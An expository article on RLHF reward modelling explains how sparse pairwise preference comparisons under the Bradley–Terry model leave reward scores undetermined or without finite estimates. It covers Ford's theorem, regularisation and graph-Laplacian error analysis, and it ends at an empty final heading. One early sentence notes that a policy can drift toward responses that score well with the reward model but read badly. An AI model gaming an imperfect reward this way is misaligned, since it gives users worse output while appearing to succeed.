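# How sparse preference comparisons leave learned rewards underdetermined or inconsistent

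## How do comparisons become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or making a simulated robot do a convincing backflip. Usually, people compare two behaviours and record which is better. Developers fit a scoring function to these records and then train the AI system to score highly.

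People can judge only a tiny share of the possible pairs of behaviours. How much their judgements settle depends on which pairs they cover as well as how many. Two thousand judgements can fix a whole set of scores if they link every behaviour to every other through some chain, but if the pairs have no behaviours in common, they fix at most two thousand separate differences, with no way to relate one to another.

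### From labels to a trained system

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect preference data by having someone read two or more responses to a prompt and mark the best one. Each judgement that one response is better than another is called a label. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, which is called the policy at this stage. They sample responses from it, score them with the reward model, and make high-scoring responses more likely.

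OpenAI used this pipeline to train InstructGPT, the model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Human evaluators preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The reward model is imperfect, so a policy trained only to maximise its scores can drift into responses that score well but read badly. In the last step, developers therefore usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, also covers direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model. This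 method makes the same assumption about how scores turn into preferences.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can use that check as the reward. Liu and colleagues regard this approach and RLHF as complementary, because an automatic check does not capture tone, helpfulness or safety. AI judges also now provide many of the labels that people used to provide, which changes the cost and biases of the data, but each label still compares only one pair of responses.

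### Why people compare instead of grading

People use a 1-to-5 scale differently, which is a problem for grading responses directly, even though grading looks simpler and would put every response on one scale at once. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators made aesthetic judgements both by grading single items and by comparing items. One annotator's average grade was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme grades (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons agreed somewhat better with the group's consensus ranking, with rank correlations from 0.777 to 0.923 across annotators, versus 0.714 to 0.870 for grades. A smaller test with eight participants, in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), found comparisons faster and more consistent than direct ratings.

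Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the same reason in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which brought the approach to modern deep learning. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested whether comparisons help the learning algorithm, apart from human inconsistency, by giving it exact scores from the simulator. On simulated robotics tasks, comparisons still worked much better than scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

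Collecting comparisons has another advantage over asking people to write model answers because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

A comparison, however, relates a response to only one other response, while a grade, even an unreliable one, relates it to every other graded response. Placing more responses on a common scale requires chains of comparisons and assumptions about how to interpret them.

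### The Bradley–Terry model

Ernst Zermelo published the standard assumption in 1929, long before RLHF, as a way to rate players from tournament results, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) describes its use since then in sport, consumer choice and dominance among animals. Christiano and colleagues applied it to short video clips of an AI system's behaviour. With 700 queries to a human rater, they nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. On Atari games they used 5,500 queries, with more mixed results. About 900 queries in under an hour were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

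In the Bradley–Terry model each item i has a score s_i, and the probability that i beats j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An item that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has about a 95% chance. When the items are behaviours or responses, the score is the reward.

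To estimate the scores from data, write w_ij for the number of labels in which i beat j. The log-likelihood of the whole dataset is then

ℓ(s) = Σ w_ij · log P(i beats j), summed over all ordered pairs (i, j),

and the fitted scores are the ones that make ℓ as large as possible. Take a single pair with ten labels, of which i won eight. With d for the gap s_i − s_j and p for the win probability that d implies, the log-likelihood is 8 log p + 2 log(1 − p). Its slope with respect to d is 8 − 10p, which is zero at p = 0.8. A win probability of 0.8 means odds of four to one, and the gap is the logarithm of the odds, so d = ln 4 = 1.39.

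For a language model the arithmetic is the same, but the scores come from a neural network instead of a table. This network, the reward model, is typically a language model with an extra output that produces one number. Training adjusts its weights to maximise the sum above, with the network's output for a prompt and response in place of s_i. The network can therefore score text that no one has compared.

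The model makes strong assumptions about people. It gives each response one true score and assumes that all judges choose in the same way. It also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two scores grows. Christiano and colleagues rejected this last assumption and built in a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

The formula cannot determine the level of the scores. Adding the same constant c to every score leaves each difference unchanged, because (s_i + c) − (s_j + c) = s_i − s_j. Scores of 0 and 1.39 make the same prediction as scores of 100 and 101.39, so no number of labels can distinguish them. Researchers therefore set the level by convention. Newman's scale makes the average score zero, and Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to average zero because the rewards' position was "underdetermined by our learning problem". Below, a set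 of scores is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, apart from this constant.

With language models, the reward is even less determined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that if every label compares two responses to the same prompt, a separate constant can be added to each prompt's scores without changing any predicted preference. This is mostly harmless for training a policy. Under the penalised objective above, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(reward/τ). Adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt multiplies these weights by the same factor, which cancels. The constants do matter to anyone who compares scores across prompts, for instance to decide which of two prompts the system handled better.

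### The comparison graph and the win graph

A graph can show which pairs of responses have labels. Suppose a prompt has five responses, A to E, and people have given fifteen labels. They compared A with B ten times, and A won eight. They compared B with C four times, and B won three. They compared D with E once, and D won. Three of the ten possible pairs therefore have labels.

The comparison graph has a node for each response and an undirected edge for each pair with at least one label, weighted by the number of labels. Here it has an edge of weight 10 between A and B, one of weight 4 between B and C, and one of weight 1 between D and E. A component is a set of nodes linked to each other, directly or through other nodes, and to no node outside the set. This graph has two components, {A, B, C} and {D, E}. A graph is connected when it has only one component.

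Within a component, score differences add along the edges. A is ahead of B by ln 4 and B is ahead of C by ln 3, so A is ahead of C by ln 12, or about 2.48. The model therefore predicts that A would beat C twelve times in thirteen, although nobody has compared them. C and D are in different components, so the labels don't determine the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to the scores of both D and E, or subtracting 100 from both, would leave the fit to all fifteen labels unchanged.

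The win graph keeps the direction of the results, with an arrow from i to j if i beat j at least once. In the example, arrows run both ways between A and B and between B and C, because each side won at least once, while a single arrow runs from D to E. A directed graph is strongly connected when every node can reach every other by following the arrows. The part with A, B and C is strongly connected, but the part with D and E is not, since no arrow leaves E.

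Strong connectedness is the harder condition to meet. Suppose one more label has C beating D. The comparison graph is now connected, but the arrows lead only from C to D to E, and never back. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) restates the classical result that a unique set of finite best-fitting scores exists exactly when the win graph is strongly connected, so these labels do not produce one. A further label in which E beats C would complete the route back.

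### What preference data look like

Real preference data for language models look much more like D and E than like A, B and C. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the typical case as N responses with only N/2 comparisons, so each response is compared only once. The paper contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from rival language models and the items being scored are the models themselves. In the data it cites, 130 models had more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of about 200 for every possible pair of models. The same formula is used in both settings, but each score in Chatbot Arena is based on far more comparisons.

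*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, is one of the largest recent open datasets of human preferences. It contains 40,476 samples, each with a prompt or conversation and two responses from different language models. Three to five of more than 6,400 annotators judged each sample, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed best, about 121,000 in total. If no response appears in more than one sample, the comparison graph has 80,952 responses as nodes, joined by edges into 40,476 separate pairs. The repeated judgements make each edge more reliable but add no edges. The researchers also discarded samples on which even the three closest judgements disagreed widely, which partly explains the high agreement in the published data.

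Three labels per pair is more than usual. MultiPref, another public dataset, has four for each of its 10,461 pairs, covering 5,323 prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref for training but kept only one randomly chosen label per pair, to imitate "typical RLHF data collection".

Other datasets have a few responses per prompt. The dataset in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has 5,386 pairs over 2,243 prompts, with 2,357 accepted responses and 5,329 rejected ones. Nearly 96% of the prompts have exactly one accepted response, and most have two or three rejected ones. When a prompt has one accepted response, its comparison graph is a star centered on that response, with no edges among the rejected ones. Every arrow in the win graph points from the accepted response to a rejected one, so the graph is never strongly connected. In 91% of the pairs, an expert wrote the accepted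 response. The labels therefore mostly rank expert writing above model writing, and don't show which of the model's own responses was best.

InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine implies an order for all 36 pairs, so the comparison graph for that prompt is complete. No edges connect those responses to the responses for any other prompt.

For each prompt in the NVIDIA dataset, labellers compared only two of the vast number of responses a language model could give. This is a more useful measure of sparsity than the share of all possible response pairs that were labelled, which is about one in 81,000. That share somewhat overstates the problem because it includes pairs of answers to different prompts, such as one about cooking and one about tax, and a policy never has to choose between those. The private data of the leading AI companies may differ.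 Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process.

### Two ways for the data to fall short

The labels may not determine the scores. In the example with fifteen labels, many different sets of scores fit equally well, and some rank D above A while others rank it below. The labels are correct but have no bearing on how D compares with A. Another thousand labels on A against B would not help, but a single comparison between the two components would.

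The labels may also be inconsistent with every possible set of scores. If people consistently prefer C to D, D to E, and E to C, their preferences are cyclic, and no three scores can reproduce them because C would have to score higher than itself. Scores can represent ordinary disagreement over one pair. For example, if A beats B eight times in ten, a gap of 1.39 in the Bradley–Terry model accounts for both the wins and the losses. But if each pair in the cycle has the same number of labels, the model gives C, D and E the same score and predicts 50/50 odds for every pair, just as it would if people had no preference.

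More labels on new pairs tend to make the reward less underdetermined, but they may also reveal inconsistencies. If each response appears in only one pair, the labels leave the relative scores of almost all responses undetermined, and they cannot form a cycle even if the labelers' preferences are cyclic.

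## When do comparisons determine the scores at all?

Even when a chain of comparisons links two items, the best-fitting gap between their scores may be infinite if one item in a pair along the chain won every label for that pair. More labels on the same pairs usually fix this problem, but they cannot connect separate components.

### Free constants between components

In the example with fifteen labels, shifting the scores of D and E together left the fit unchanged. The same holds for every component, so a comparison graph with c components leaves c constants free.

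The usual convention, an average score of zero, fixes one of the c free constants and leaves c − 1 undetermined. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend this convention because it minimizes the total variance of the estimated scores. But no convention adds information about how the components compare. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, write that "no amount of data" on a disconnected graph can rank items from different components.

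For reward models, the harm depends on whether the breaks separate responses to the same prompt. If all the responses to each prompt form one component, the only free constants are per-prompt ones, which cancel in training. But if annotators judged two separate pairs of responses to the same prompt, the labels don't determine how the responses in one pair score relative to those in the other, and the policy has to choose among all four.

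### Infinite gaps

In the earlier example with fifteen labels, D beat E in the only label they had. The log-likelihood of that label is about −0.31 if D is 1 point ahead, −0.05 at 3 points and −0.00005 at 10. It keeps rising towards zero but never reaches it, so no finite gap fits best. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of scores that makes the data most probable, therefore does not exist. The same thing happens if one group of items won every comparison against the rest, because raising the whole group's scores always improves the fit.

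The Bradley–Terry model never gives a win probability of exactly 0 or 1, so under the model an infinite fitted gap arises only because data is limited. This is common when items differ a lot. Ten labels on a pair all go the same way about 4% of the time if the true gap is 1, but 62% of the time if it is 3.

With enough labels, the weaker item in a pair eventually wins a comparison. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, restate the standard result that, for a fixed set of items, the estimates converge to the true scores if the comparison graph is connected and the number of labels on every edge grows without limit. A connected graph is therefore enough to make the scores identifiable, but it doesn't guarantee a finite estimate from the labels in hand.

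### Ford's theorem

Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a unique finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists exactly when the win graph is strongly connected. Zermelo had derived a similar result in 1929.

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, states the same condition in terms of groups. For every division of the items into two non-empty groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. If there is no route along the arrows from i to j, put i and everything reachable from i into one group. No arrow leaves that group, so no item in it has beaten an item outside it.

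To see that the condition is necessary, suppose it fails, so that no item in some group L has ever beaten an item in the remaining group H. Adding a positive amount t to every score in H leaves the differences within each group unchanged. If items from the two groups have been compared, the item from H won every time, and each of those labels becomes more probable as t grows. Any finite set of scores can then be improved, so no best set exists. If items from the two groups have never been compared, the likelihood is the same for every t, so no set of scores is uniquely best.

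The other direction has two steps. Suppose the win graph is strongly connected, with n items and m labels.

1. *A best set of scores exists.* Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The arrows give a route of at most n − 1 steps from the lowest item to the highest, and each step goes from a winner to the item it beat. The route climbs by R in total, so on at least one step an item beat another that scores at least R/(n − 1) higher. The log-likelihood of that upset is below −R/(n − 1), and no other label can contribute more than zero. Giving every item the same score achieves −m ln 2. Any scores with R above (n − 1)·m·ln 2 therefore fit worse than a tie among all the items. The search can be limited to a bounded range, and a continuous function reaches its maximum there.
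2. *Only one exists.* The function log P(i beats j) is strictly concave in the gap s_i − s_j, which means that its graph always bends downwards. If two sets of scores were equally good but disagreed about the gap on some compared pair, their average would fit better than either. They must therefore agree on every compared pair. Since the comparison graph is connected, they agree on all differences.

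Hunter's proof likewise uses only the fact that the comparison graph is connected to show uniqueness, but it requires wins in both directions to show existence.

When the condition fails, some gaps may still be finite. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show how to sort every pair by looking for routes in the win graph:

| Routes between i and j | Fitted probability that i beats j |
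|---|---|
| In both directions | Strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Only from i to j | 1 |
| Only from j to i | 0 |
| In neither direction | Arbitrary: any value fits equally well |

A pair can fall into the last row even when the comparison graph is connected. Suppose one accepted response beat three rejected responses once each, a common pattern in the datasets described above. The accepted response gets a fitted probability of 1 against each of them. No route leads from one rejected response to another, so their order is arbitrary. With repeated labels on the same three pairs, the rejected responses would eventually win some comparisons, which would settle their order.

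### One label per pair

Connecting n items takes at least n − 1 edges, and a connected graph with exactly that many is a tree. Removing any edge splits a tree in two, so that edge holds all the comparisons between the two parts. If the edge has only one label, no item in one part has beaten an item in the other, and Ford's condition fails. A tree with one label per edge therefore never gives a finite estimate.

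The likelihood leads to the same conclusion. Because a tree has no loops, we can place each winner t points above the loser it faced without conflict. The log-likelihood is then −(n − 1)·log(1 + exp(−t)), which approaches zero as t grows, so maximizing it makes all n − 1 gaps infinite.

Repeating the labels helps only if both items win at least once on every edge. In a tree of 101 items where each compared pair has a true gap of 1, ten labels on each of the 100 edges give only about a 1% chance that the estimate exists, because a single unanimous edge prevents it from existing. With twenty labels on each edge, the chance is about 83%.

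Comparing more pairs doesn't guarantee a finite estimate either. A finite estimate requires a strongly connected win graph, and when each pair has only one label, that requires cycles of wins, like the earlier one whose best fit is a three-way tie. Judges who always agreed with a single strict ranking would never produce a finite estimate, even if they labelled every pair a thousand times. The estimated gap between two items' scores depends on how often judges disagree about the pair or contradict themselves.

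### An order that no label supports

Fitting software almost always returns finite scores, even when the comparisons don't determine them. Suppose annotators judged four responses to one prompt. A beat B in eight of ten labels, C beat D in six of ten, and nobody compared a response from one pair with a response from the other. A's fitted score is then ln 4, or 1.39, above B's, and C's is ln 1.5, or 0.41, above D's. Adding any constant to the scores of both A and B fits the labels equally well, so the labels don't determine how one pair scores relative to the other.

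A common way to get a single answer is to subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood, such as λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. When λ is very small, the penalty barely changes the gaps within the pairs, but it still determines the constant between the pairs because changing that constant doesn't affect the likelihood. The sum of squares is smallest when each pair is centered on zero, which gives the middle column below.

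| Response | Two separate pairs, small penalty | After ten B–C labels, split 5–5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 1.14 |
| B | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| D | −0.20 | −0.65 |

The scores in the middle column put A above C and D above B, but no label supports either ranking. A ranks above C only because A beat B by a wider margin than C beat D, and that margin would be the same if A were a poor answer and B a terrible one. A million more labels on the same two pairs, in the same proportions, would not change these scores.

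Ten labels between B and C, split evenly, are enough to reverse the ranking of B and D. The penalised fit had predicted that D would beat B 62% of the time, but the fit to the linked data predicts that B will beat D 60% of the time. B and C tie, and both rank above D. The data now determine every gap between scores, so a small penalty no longer matters.

If annotators had instead added a single B–C label, and B had won, the comparison graph would also be connected. But without the penalty, the fitted gap between B and C would be infinite, putting both A and B infinitely far above C and D. The label determines the gap's direction, but the penalty still determines its size.

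### What regularisation decides

Regularisation methods, which favour moderate scores, give an answer even where the likelihood does not determine the scores, so the method settles any questions that the labels leave open.

A prior is a probability distribution over the scores, chosen before seeing the labels. With a bell-shaped prior centered on zero, choosing the most probable scores given the labels is equivalent to using the squared penalty. *ChoiceRank* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) uses a Gamma prior for each item's strength, which is the exponential of its score. It proves that with a suitable Gamma prior, the most probable scores are unique whatever the structure of the comparisons.

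Even with that guarantee, the answer depends on the choice of prior as well as the labels. In the four-response example, a very weak Gamma prior makes the strengths in each pair add up to the same total. The predicted chance that A beats C is then 57%, and that D beats B is 67%, whereas both are 62% under the squared penalty. The labels are the same in both cases and give no reason to prefer either prior.

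Hunter suggested giving every item a tiny fraction of a win against every other item, which makes the win graph strongly connected automatically. If D's only label is a win over E, adding a hundredth of a win to each side puts D ahead by 4.6, while adding a thousandth puts it ahead by 6.9. The squared penalty is just as sensitive. Using it on the same single label gives these results:

| Penalty strength λ | Fitted gap | Predicted chance that D beats E |
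|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 5.8 | 99.7% |

Stopping training early acts as an implicit penalty. If each item has its own score, a step of gradient ascent on a label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. Training therefore never changes the average score of a component, so the starting scores determine the constants between components. In the four-response example, starting every score at zero gives the same order as the squared penalty. Starting C and D at 2 would put both above A.

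When a pair has only one label, the gap between its scores keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. With small steps from zero, the gap reaches 2.9 after 10 units of time, 5.3 after 100 and 7.6 after 1,000. A user who sees the scores barely moving might think training has finished. Butler and Whelan note that a fitting procedure usually reaches its iteration limit because some of the estimates don't exist. The behavior is more complicated in neural reward models, where responses share parameters, so a label on one pair also moves the scores of others.

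Another approach is to confine the scores to a fixed range. Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019), in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, show that without such a limit the average squared error is infinite, because there is always some chance that one item beats all the others. However, the limit can bias the estimates. They simulated 25 items with true scores from −1 to 1 and five comparisons for every pair, and restricted the estimates to the same range. The estimates were too low for the best items and too high for the worst, because an item whose true score is 1 can be estimated too low but never too high. Allowing estimates between −2 and 2 greatly reduced this bias, and they prove that a wider range of this kind keeps the error at the best achievable rate.

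Some researchers drop the items that prevent a finite estimate. Hunter analysed the 2002 NASCAR season, in which 87 drivers entered at least one of 36 races. Four of them came last in every race they entered, so no finite estimate existed until he removed them. Han, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model*, likewise removed tennis players who had never won or never lost in 2017. This works when only a few items are affected. In a preference dataset where each response appears in only one labelled comparison, every response has either never won or never lost, so all of them would be removed.

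Regularisation shrinks infinite estimates, which is almost certainly an improvement because true gaps are finite under the model. It also centres separate components on the same value, which is harder to justify in general. Equal averages would be a sensible guess if all four responses in the example were random samples from one language model. But if A and B came from a much weaker model than C and D, the guess would be wrong, and we could not detect the error from the labels.

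### When does a finite estimate probably exist?

One can check Ford's condition only after collecting the labels. To plan ahead, one needs to know how likely a design is to satisfy it, which depends on how many comparisons there are and how far apart the true scores are.

Let n be the number of items, and let M be the exponential of the gap between the highest and lowest true scores, which is the odds that the best item beats the worst. A gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, and a gap of 6 means about 400 to 1.

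Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, studied the case where every pair of items is compared the same fixed number of times while the number of items, n, grows. They showed that the estimates become accurate if M does not grow too quickly. According to Bong and Rinaldo, Simons and Yao's argument that an estimate exists works whenever M grows more slowly than n/log n.

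Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical as the number of items, n, grows. Han and colleagues (2020) analyzed the case where each pair is compared with probability p, so each item has about np comparisons if no pair is repeated. They proved that the chance of a unique finite estimate approaches 1 as n grows, provided that np grows faster than M·log n.

A rough derivation of this starts from the chance that an item loses every comparison. Even the weakest item has at least a 1/(1 + M) chance of winning each comparison, so the probability that it loses all np of them is at most about exp(−np/(1 + M)). Since this could happen to any of the n items, np has to exceed roughly (1 + M)·log n before it becomes unlikely. The full proof applies a similar argument to every possible split of the items into two groups. Larger groups are less likely to lose every comparison with the remaining items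 because many more comparisons cross the split.

When all the true scores are equal, M is 1 and a finite estimate requires about 2·log n comparisons per item, while a connected comparison graph needs only about log n. For 1,000 items, that is roughly 14 comparisons per item versus 7. Han and colleagues ran simulations with equal scores and p = log n/n, at sizes from 1,000 to 15,000 items with 1,000 runs at each size, and no run produced a finite estimate.

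Their other simulations show how much the range of true scores matters. The last three columns below give the share of runs in which Ford's condition failed.

| Items | Average comparisons per item | M = 1 (equal scores) | M = √n | M = n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 26% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 33 | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| 500 | 23 | 1% | 56% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 56 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

With 500 items and 23 comparisons per item, the comparisons almost always determine the scores if the items are equally good, and almost never do if the scores span 6.2 points, the natural logarithm of 500. Models that also estimate the effects of covariates, such as measured features of the items, need even more data. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives the condition for the estimates to exist, which is that the number of comparisons per item grows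 faster than the number of covariates times log n.

These results apply to pairs chosen uniformly at random, but Bong and Rinaldo give a condition for any comparison graph. They weight each compared pair by its number of labels times P(i beats j)·P(j beats i). This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.045 for a score gap of 3, so lopsided matches get little weight. If the spectral gap of the weighted graph, a measure of how well connected it is, is at least 2·log n, then Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√n. The theorem reproduces the existence conditions for both earlier designs.

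Under this weighting, the gaps that matter are those between items people actually compare, so a wide overall range need not prevent finite scores. Suppose there are seven items spaced 1 point apart and sixty labels. If all sixty labels compare the top and bottom items, the chance of a finite estimated gap between them is only about 14%, because the bottom item so rarely wins. Spreading the labels over the six neighbouring pairs, ten on each, raises the chance to about 77% and also gives scores to the five items in between.

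Han and colleagues (2026) studied random designs in which some pairs are far more likely to be compared than others. If the true scores lie within a bounded range and n times the smallest comparison probability grows faster than (log n)², a unique estimate exists with probability approaching 1. The other comparison probabilities can exceed the smallest by any amount.

A preference dataset for a language model doesn't meet this condition as a whole, since responses to different prompts have no chance of being compared. Within one prompt, there are usually too few responses for theorems about growing n to be much use, but Ford's condition is easy to check directly. The NVIDIA dataset described earlier has three judgements for each isolated pair. If each judgement counts as a plain win or loss and each response has its own score, the gap between the two scores can only be ln 2 (about 0.69),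 after a 2–1 split, or infinite, after a unanimous result.

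## How precisely does a connected graph fix the scores?

Even when a comparison graph is connected and every fitted gap is finite, the estimated scores can be far from the true ones. The error depends on the number of labels and how they are spread across pairs of items. Two designs with the same number of items and labels can differ threefold in their worst error, and the difference grows with the number of items.

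### The information in a set of labels

For a single pair with m labels, of which i won w, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap d is again w − mp, where p is the win probability that d implies. As d rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), so the slope falls at the rate m·p(1 − p). This rate is the Fisher information. When it is large, the log-likelihood has a sharp peak, and only a narrow range of gaps fits well. With plenty of labels, the variance of the estimated gap is roughly 1 divided by the information, and its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the random error.

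Each label adds p(1 − p), the weight introduced earlier, to the information about the gap between two scores. In the first example, A beat B in eight of ten labels, so the information is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6. The standard error is 1/√1.6 = 0.79, on an estimated gap of 1.39. When two scores differ by 3, five or six labels give about as much information as one label on an evenly matched pair.

Nobody compared A with C, so the estimate of that gap has to go through B, and the errors of both steps accumulate. The variance is 0.63 for A against B plus 1.33 for B against C, or 1.96 in total, and the standard error is 1.40. The fitted odds of twelve to one could easily be three to one or forty-nine to one, which are the values one standard error either way. (With so few labels, the approximation is rough.)

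Four direct labels between A and C would provide a second route. They would add only 0.28 units of information to the 0.51 from the chain, because the match is so lopsided, but the standard error would still fall to 1.12. Variances add along a chain and information adds across separate routes, just as electrical resistances add in series and their reciprocals, conductances, add in parallel.

### The Laplacian and effective resistance

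For larger graphs we need a matrix to keep track of all the chains and routes. The graph Laplacian, L, has each node's total edge weight on the diagonal and minus the edge weights elsewhere. For A, B and C, weighted by the number of labels, it looks like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| B | −10 | 14 | −4 |
| C | 0 | −4 | 4 |

For any list of scores x, the product xᵀLx equals the sum of w_ij·(x_i − x_j)² over the edges, where w_ij is the weight of the edge between i and j. In this example, the sum is 10(x_A − x_B)² + 4(x_B − x_C)². Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the sum.

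Replacing each label count m_ij in L with m_ij·p_ij(1 − p_ij) gives the Fisher information matrix for the scores. The error of the maximum-likelihood estimate can then be derived from this matrix in three steps.

1. At the true scores, the slope of the log-likelihood for each item is its actual wins minus its expected wins. Call the list of these differences g. It averages zero over repeated datasets, and its covariance matrix is L, because each label has variance p(1 − p).
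2. Near the true scores, the log-likelihood is close to a parabola. The peak of that parabola lies L⁺g away from the true scores, where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L. (L has no ordinary inverse because of the free constant, and L⁺ inverts it among scores that average zero.)
3. The covariance matrix of L⁺g is L⁺LL⁺, which simplifies to L⁺. The variance of the estimated gap between i and j is therefore L⁺_ii + L⁺_jj − 2L⁺_ij.

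If every edge is treated as a resistor whose conductance is its weight, the expression in step 3 is the voltage difference between i and j when one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j. This is called the effective resistance between i and j, and it is approximately the variance of their estimated gap. Adding a label to any pair can lower this resistance but never raises it.

The spectral gap, λ₂, is a single measure of how tightly the whole graph constrains the scores. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. The smallest is always zero, because adding the same constant to every score changes none of the differences between them, and λ₂ is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. λ₂ is also the smallest value that xᵀLx can take when the scores x average zero and their squares sum to 1. The x that gives this minimum is the pattern of errors that the labels constrain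 least, often one in which the scores of one group of items are too high and the rest are too low. Han and colleagues (2026) note that the largest effective resistance in a graph of n items lies between 1/(nλ₂) and 2/λ₂. This range is wide, so a small spectral gap does not always mean that individual pairs have large errors.

### Ten items and 900 labels

Suppose ten items are equally good and annotators can provide 900 labels, spread evenly over the edges of the chosen graph. Each label then contributes 0.25 units of information. The table gives the largest standard error for any pair in each graph. The spectral gaps are calculated by weighting each edge by its number of labels.

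| Comparison graph | Edges | Labels per edge | Spectral gap | Worst-pair standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 9 | 100 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Two complete groups of five, joined by one edge | 21 | 43 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Ring | 10 | 90 | 34 | 0.33 |
| Star | 9 | 100 | 100 | 0.28 |
| Complete graph | 45 | 20 | 200 | 0.20 |

On the path, each edge has 100 × 0.25 = 25 units of information and so a resistance of 0.04. The two ends are separated by nine edges in series, which gives a total resistance of 0.36 and an error of √0.36 = 0.60. Closing the path into a ring adds a second route between every pair and nearly halves the worst error. The star has the same number of edges as the path, but any two items are at most two steps apart. In the complete graph, each edge has few labels, but every pair has one direct route and eight routes through a single other item.

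An error of 0.60 would make it look as if one of two equally good items were preferred 65% of the time. To match the complete graph's precision, the path would need nine times as many labels, or 8,100. With n items and a fixed number of labels, the path's worst standard error is √(n − 1) times the complete graph's, which is about ten times for 100 items. The star's worst standard error is 1.4 times the complete graph's, however many items there are.

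The star's low standard error depends on the items being evenly matched. If the central item is 3 points better than the rest, each label contributes 0.045 units of information instead of 0.25, and the standard error between two outer items rises from 0.28 to 0.67, which is higher than the path's. In the preference datasets described earlier, the centre of a star is often an expert's response, and a model wrote the others. If the expert's response is much better, the labels measure the differences among the model's responses poorly, even when there are many labels.

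The five designs are equally precise on the pairs that annotators compared, with a root-mean-square standard error of 0.20 over the 900 labels in each. This follows because, in any connected graph, the sum over the edges of conductance times effective resistance is n − 1. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove more generally that the best achievable error on the compared pairs has the same order for every connected graph. A test on fresh labels from the same pairs would therefore do little to reveal a bad design. The path and the complete graph would predict those labels about equally well, although their errors on the worst pair differ by a factor of three.

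### One weak bridge

Each item is directly compared with an average of 4.2 others in the graph with two groups of five, and with only 2 in the ring. The two-group graph still has the larger worst error because only one edge, called a bridge, connects its groups.

All the current between the groups must cross the bridge, so its resistance counts in full for every pair on opposite sides. The bridge has 43 of the 900 labels, less than 5%, but accounts for 56% of the variance for the worst pair. Within each group, where estimates were already precise, the extra edges reduce the standard error to 0.19, slightly lower than in the complete graph.

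Suppose two groups of 500 equally good items have ten labels on every pair within each group, but only ten labels on a single pair linking the groups. There are about 2.5 million labels in total, and the average item is compared directly with 499 others. But the standard error of the score difference between the groups is still 0.63, almost exactly what the ten linking labels would give alone. Collecting a thousand times as many labels within the groups would leave it at 0.63. The spectral gap is at most 0.04, whereas it would be about 5,000 if the same number of labels were spread evenly over all pairs.

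Errors in the bridge labels are also shared across each group, so if the labels happen to favour one side, the scores of all 500 items on that side rise together relative to the other 500. The ranking within each group can be almost perfect while the best items in one group score below mediocre items in the other. Such a graph could arise if annotators mostly compared responses from the same language model.

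A group with several edges to the rest is only somewhat safer. The resistance between two items on opposite sides of a split is at least 1 divided by the total conductance of the edges that cross it. Average degree, the mean number of edges per item, doesn't measure this total because it counts edges regardless of where they lead.

### The best and worst designs

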